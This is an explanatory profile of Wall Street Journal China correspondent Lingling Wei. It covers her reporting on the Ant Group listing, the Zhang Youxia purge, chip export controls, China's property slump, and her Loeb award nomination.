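The December article cited Xi's decision to block Ant Group's share listing as a recent sign of his priorities. Jack Ma, a founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled Ant, a financial technology company. Its listing would have been the largest ever, at more than $34 billion. Wei and Jing Yang had broken the story of Xi's decision on November 12. The China Project's *Editor's note for Thursday, November 12, 2020* (2020) quotes their main finding, from Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, that Xi "personally made the decision" after Ma infuriated government leaders.

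Much of the background was already public. On October 24 Ma had told a Shanghai audience that included senior regulators that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, citing a "significant change" in the regulatory environment. On November 5 Zhai, Zhu and Leng (2020) wrote in the Reuters article *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* that a report on public reaction to the speech had reached Xi and other leaders. Top leaders then asked for an investigation, and officials including Liu He, the former trade negotiator, gave written instructions. Yang and Wei added that Xi himself had made the decision. Ant did not immediately respond to questions about their article, according to a Reuters summary in Malay Mail (2020).

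The two news organizations differed over a draft rule on online lending that regulators published the day before the suspension. Ant found borrowers and passed most of the lending on to banks, so only 2% of the loans it had arranged were on its own books. The draft required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank, which would have tied up far more of Ant's money. The Journal, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Straight From the Top*, reported that regulators made the draft tougher than planned "with Mr. Xi's blessing". But sources told Zhai and colleagues that large lenders knew the details weeks before publication. One of Ant's competitors had already told investors to expect a figure of 20% to 30%. Ant denied knowing the details in advance. Regulators had evidently wanted stricter rules before Ma spoke, so his speech probably affected the rules' timing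 and severity more than their basic purpose.

Later reporting also added to the explanation for Xi's decision. By December Wei was emphasizing Xi's concern that Ant put its own profits ahead of controlling financial risk. In February 2021 the Journal reported another reason, which Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* summarizes. Investigators had found that politically connected investors, behind layers of investment firms, stood to profit from the listing. One early investor was a firm whose partners included a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Economy suggested to Wei in 2026 that Ma's popularity had made him an alternative source of authority, and Wei agreed. These motives are compatible, and no outsider can say which mattered most to Xi.

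The government soon moved in the direction Wei had described. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and that summer the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, wiping out most of a large private industry. But in February 2025, with the economy weak, Xi invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a meeting in Beijing and promised them support.

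## Chief China correspondent, reporting from New York

Wei's first title in New York was senior China correspondent. Telum Media's *The WSJ restructures China operations*, an undated notice about the paper's staff, gives her that title and says she was previously based in Beijing, so it was published no earlier than her move in May 2020. She had been promoted to chief China correspondent by 2022, when a U.S. Chamber of Commerce conference biography used that title.

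The Telum notice shows how the Journal rearranged its China coverage after losing most of its correspondents there. Jeremy Page, still in Beijing, was the other senior China correspondent and led on geopolitics and diplomacy. Wei led on Chinese economic policy and trade, particularly commercial ties with the United States. Josh Chin, whom China had expelled in February 2020, ran general news from the mainland and Taiwan with a team of reporters described in the notice as "scattered". Sofia McFarland, a deputy bureau chief in New York, coordinated the China reporters in the United States. Wei therefore covered much the same subject as she had in Beijing, and was now closer to her American sources on trade.

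Her field has since widened a little. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography from 2026 adds U.S.-China relations, which the 2022 one leaves out. It also calls her the author of the "award-winning WSJ China newsletter", without naming the award. The 2022 biography does not mention a newsletter, so she probably took it on after 2022.

She was also on the team behind "Missing Minister", a Journal investigative podcast series that won the New York Press Club's national podcast award in 2025. The title presumably refers to Qin Gang, the foreign minister who vanished from public view in June 2023 and lost his post a month later. Senior Chinese officials sometimes disappear for weeks or months without explanation, and in January 2026 Wei had to work out whether this had happened to the country's top general.

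### The Zhang Youxia story

Zhang Youxia was second only to Xi on the Central Military Commission, the party body that oversees the armed forces. He was 75, a longtime friend of Xi's, and one of the few Chinese officers with combat experience. He had helped Xi modernize the military for more than a decade, and in 2022 Xi kept him on past the usual retirement age.

Wei described the reporting to the Hoover Institution a week after the news broke. The first claims that Zhang had disappeared, and that Xi had probably detained him, came from overseas China watchers and a couple of well-known social media accounts. Such rumors are common and often wrong. The Journal began investigating in earnest after Zhang did not attend a mid-January study session led by Xi, which Wei called "the kind of meeting that you do not miss".

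By Friday, January 23, Wei and her colleagues had confirmed the story of the investigation, but she told her editors, "let's wait for one more signal". The Politburo, the party's main decision-making body, was due to meet soon, and if Zhang missed that meeting too, the Journal would publish. That night the reporters asked the defense ministry and other Chinese authorities for comment.

On Saturday afternoon Beijing announced that it was investigating Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the military's joint staff. The Journal had lost its exclusive by less than a day. Wei says she swore so much that even her sons were disgusted.

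The decision to wait still looks reasonable. A false report that Xi had detained his closest military ally would have badly damaged the Journal, and a 75-year-old general could miss a meeting because he was ill. But a second absence would only have added evidence that Zhang was missing, not shown why. The reporters needed their sources to establish the reason, and by Wei's account the sources already had.

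The Journal did get a different exclusive. It reported that the leadership had briefed senior officers on the case against Zhang on Saturday morning, before the public announcement. The officers heard allegations that Zhang had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, spent decades building political cliques to gain influence, and taken bribes from people including Li Shangfu, a former defense minister.

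When Economy credited her with being first to report the ouster, Wei corrected her. The Journal's news was that leaders had made these allegations at an internal briefing. The newspaper had not verified any of the allegations, and as of January 31 the government had not made them publicly. Wei said the Journal had warned in the article that such briefings often do not give the true or complete motives for a political decision, and she asked readers to treat it as "one data point".

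This distinction matters most for the nuclear allegation, which is easy to repeat without its context. The Journal's report can be accurate even if Zhang never leaked anything. China's leaders had to explain the fall of a widely respected general to his own officers, so they had an obvious reason to make him look bad, and few charges would do that better than treason. The briefing is good evidence of what Xi wanted the officers to believe, but much weaker evidence of what Zhang did.

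Wei had heard that the authorities arrested Zhang on his way to the study session at the Central Party School in Beijing, but she presented this as one version of events. She thought the rumors of an attempted coup were the least plausible explanation because she had found nobody who could offer evidence for one.

### Explanations for the purge

Economy then asked her to set aside her role as a reporter and say why Xi had acted. Wei agreed, but warned that she would need to do far more reporting before she could publish her answer. She based her view on her reading and on conversations with contacts in China and the United States who had talked to Chinese officials.

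Wei had no doubt that it was a political purge, and she thought the timing was related to the party congress expected in late 2027, because Xi would want full control over appointments before then. He had already removed other senior officers, which left Zhang as the "last man standing" in the military and arguably the only person who could say no to him. Wei added that the threat might exist only in Xi's mind.

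Tristan Tang, an analyst writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, proposed a more specific cause. He studied official documents and argued that Zhang and Xi had disagreed over when the military should be ready to attack Taiwan. Xi is widely reported to want it ready by 2027. Economy found the argument persuasive. Wei had spoken to Tang and thought his analysis was careful. She would not have been surprised by such a disagreement, since Zhang's forces would have to do the fighting, but she said she could not confirm it.

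Economy doubted that the coming congress was enough to explain the purge, since Xi could have let Zhang retire there. She suspected that something specific had forced him to act more than a year early, though she set the nuclear allegation aside. Wei answered that a retired Zhang would still have had the respect of senior officers and could have made trouble. Economy accepted this, noting that some retired finance officials still comment on policy in ways that seem at odds with Xi's views.

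Wei's reply explains why Xi might have preferred a purge to a retirement, but it doesn't answer Economy's question about the timing. Wei also compared the case to Xi's differences with a former premier over how to run the economy, as an example of how Xi treats people who disagree with him. The comparison is not close, because the premier, evidently Li Keqiang, served two full terms and left office in 2023 without facing any investigation. Xi had reduced the premier's influence long before that, so disagreement alone does not seem to be enough to lead to an arrest.

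By Economy's count, the purge left two members on a commission that usually has six or seven.

### Reporting from outside

Much of Wei's work from New York consists of interpreting silence, which she said is "often as loud as words" in Chinese politics. She described this as reading tea leaves about a system designed to keep outsiders guessing. When she left Beijing, she did not know whether she could go on doing her job. She compared the experience to crossing a river by feeling for the stones, a phrase associated with China's economic reforms under Deng Xiaoping.

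The method works best for subjects that involve people outside China. In late January 2026 she could describe in some detail how both sides were preparing for that spring's summit between Trump and Xi. As far as she could tell, official planning had not started. Chinese officials, who like to plan such events months ahead, were anxious and complained that they had tried to engage the Americans with little success. They suspected that Trump was preoccupied with Venezuela. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met with the Chinese side in Davos, but they did not seem to have discussed the summit in any depth.

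Informal channels were busier. Business representatives had probably already suggested to both governments what the leaders could announce, and some people were talking about reopening the consulates each country had closed. Wei also expected Xi to seek statements from Trump that would shake confidence in Taiwan's government.

Ordinary life in China is much harder to cover from New York. When Economy asked what Americans should understand better, Wei said she most wished she could report on how Chinese society is changing and what everyday people are struggling with. "China is not just Xi Jinping," she said. She added that this reporting needed more reporters and more time than anyone now has. In the 1990s, her editors in Shanghai had killed her articles about laid-off textile workers, and thirty years later she had trouble telling that kind of story because she could not be in China.

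Wei's distance from China may also affect what she covers. A reporter abroad can still reach officials, advisers and economists, or people who talk to them, but these sources mostly discuss the leadership. Laid-off workers and small-town shopkeepers are harder to reach because they rarely have contacts in New York. Wei is aware of the problem, but one correspondent can do little to correct it.

### Chips and rare earths

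Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly because they are needed to train and run artificial intelligence systems. In 2025 the Trump administration loosened these limits, first for Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market, and later for the more powerful H200. Nvidia's competitor AMD also benefited.

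Wei told the Hoover Institution that the Journal had mainly reported on the "huge lobbying efforts" behind the change, by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others. Economy had asked for her views as an analyst, so she went beyond the reporting and said the technology industry seemed to have considerable sway over Trump. He did not strike her as knowing much about technology or wanting to learn the details that make export controls important for national security. She said one could argue that his billionaire friends in the industry might easily persuade him.

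That is plausible, but lobbying is not the only possible explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given a strategic reason for the H20 sales. As Economy recalled it, he said Washington wanted to make China dependent on American technology and was selling only its fourth-best chip. A president could accept that argument without being naive about chips, although Nvidia may well have supplied it.

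Lutnick's remarks also helped defeat their own purpose. Economy said Beijing responded by indicating it did not want the H20, which probably surprised both the White House and Nvidia. Wei agreed and added that Nvidia still faced resistance from Congress and some people in the administration, so its plan to sell the H200 in China was not going smoothly either.

China's strongest controls are those on rare earths, which it used against the United States in April 2025. Economy explained that Washington had not expected them because the Trump administration believed it had more leverage, since America buys far more from China than China buys from America. But total trade matters less in such a dispute than whether a country can find another supplier. The United States depends on China for rare earths and for the active ingredients in many medicines, and China has fewer such dependencies.

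Wei saw signs that both governments are trying to reduce this exposure. She pointed to Chinese spending on semiconductors, energy and agriculture, and to American efforts to find other sources of rare earths, which she said had recently gone beyond talk. Each side's controls give the other a reason to depend on it less, though a new mine or chip industry takes years to build.

Wei thought China's leaders were newly confident but not contemptuous of the United States, which she said they still considered a formidable competitor. She saw some truth in official Chinese statements that portray America as chaotic and in decline. But she said the leadership had also noticed the recent American capture of Venezuela's president, and she thought this display of hard power could restrain Beijing over Taiwan.

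### Technology and the property collapse

Wei is more skeptical about what technology can do for the Chinese economy. Xi wants what she calls a total reset, with artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing replacing real estate as the source of growth. She thinks these industries are far too small to make up for the property collapse.

Part of her reasoning concerns debt, which she covered in Beijing. Local governments are running out of money. Xi insists that they repay their debts, so they borrow again to pay off earlier loans, and the total keeps rising while they struggle to support their own economies. A chip factory does little to solve this because local governments had for years raised much of their revenue by selling land to developers, and high-tech companies need far less land than housing did.

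Households are under strain too. A well-known Chinese economist had told Wei a few days earlier that a million families a year were losing their homes because they could not pay their mortgages. She had also heard that banks were selling foreclosed homes very cheaply to recover some of their money. The figure of a million comes from one person she did not name, and she gave it in conversation rather than in an article, but the general picture of a severe property slump does not depend on it.

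Wei's argument is also about jobs and profits. She acknowledged China's progress in electric cars and mentioned a Journal columnist who had loved driving one made by Xiaomi, which is better known for its phones. But many Chinese companies make the same products and earn little from them. "You cannot expect everybody to be high tech," she said.

In November 2025 Economy visited a Xiaomi car factory outside Beijing that was preparing to make up to 300,000 vehicles a year with only a couple of hundred people on the production floor. She was very impressed, but the visit supports Wei's point, because a factory that needs so few workers cannot employ many of the people who used to build apartments. Economy added that much of the population lacks the training to work in these industries and the income to buy their products.

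Wei compared the successful technology sectors to "states within the state" and wondered how long they could stay strong while the rest of the economy was "rotting". Their success could still spread, for instance through exports or cheaper goods, and she did not claim to know when their growth would stall. Her stronger claim is that impressive factories are a poor guide to how most Chinese people are doing, and Economy's figures support it.

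When Economy asked for a book recommendation, Wei chose *The Broken China Dream* by the political scientist Minxin Pei, which she called thought-provoking. By her summary, Pei argues that China's turn to state capitalism helped make the rise of someone like Xi inevitable. That thesis is uncomfortable for a journalist who describes the reform years as a golden era and went to Beijing in 2011 expecting China to become more like the United States.

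### The Loeb awards

Wei's most recent honor is for work outside her usual field. *Finalists named for 2026 Loebs* (Roush, 2026) lists "The Business of Babies" among three finalists for the Loeb explanatory award. She shared the entry with six Journal colleagues: Katherine Long, Ben Foldy, Dana Mattioli, Emily Glazer, Sara Randazzo and Amy Dockser Marcus. The other finalists were Kashmir Hill of The New York Times, for "A.I. Delusions", and Christian Davenport of The Washington Post, for "The Militarization of Space".

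UCLA Anderson (2026), the business school that runs the awards, announced the winners in New York on the night of October 8. Wei and her colleagues were finalists, but it is unclear whether they won. She had also been a finalist in 2007. She did not win the explanatory award between 2011 and 2023, or the international award between 2013 and 2023.
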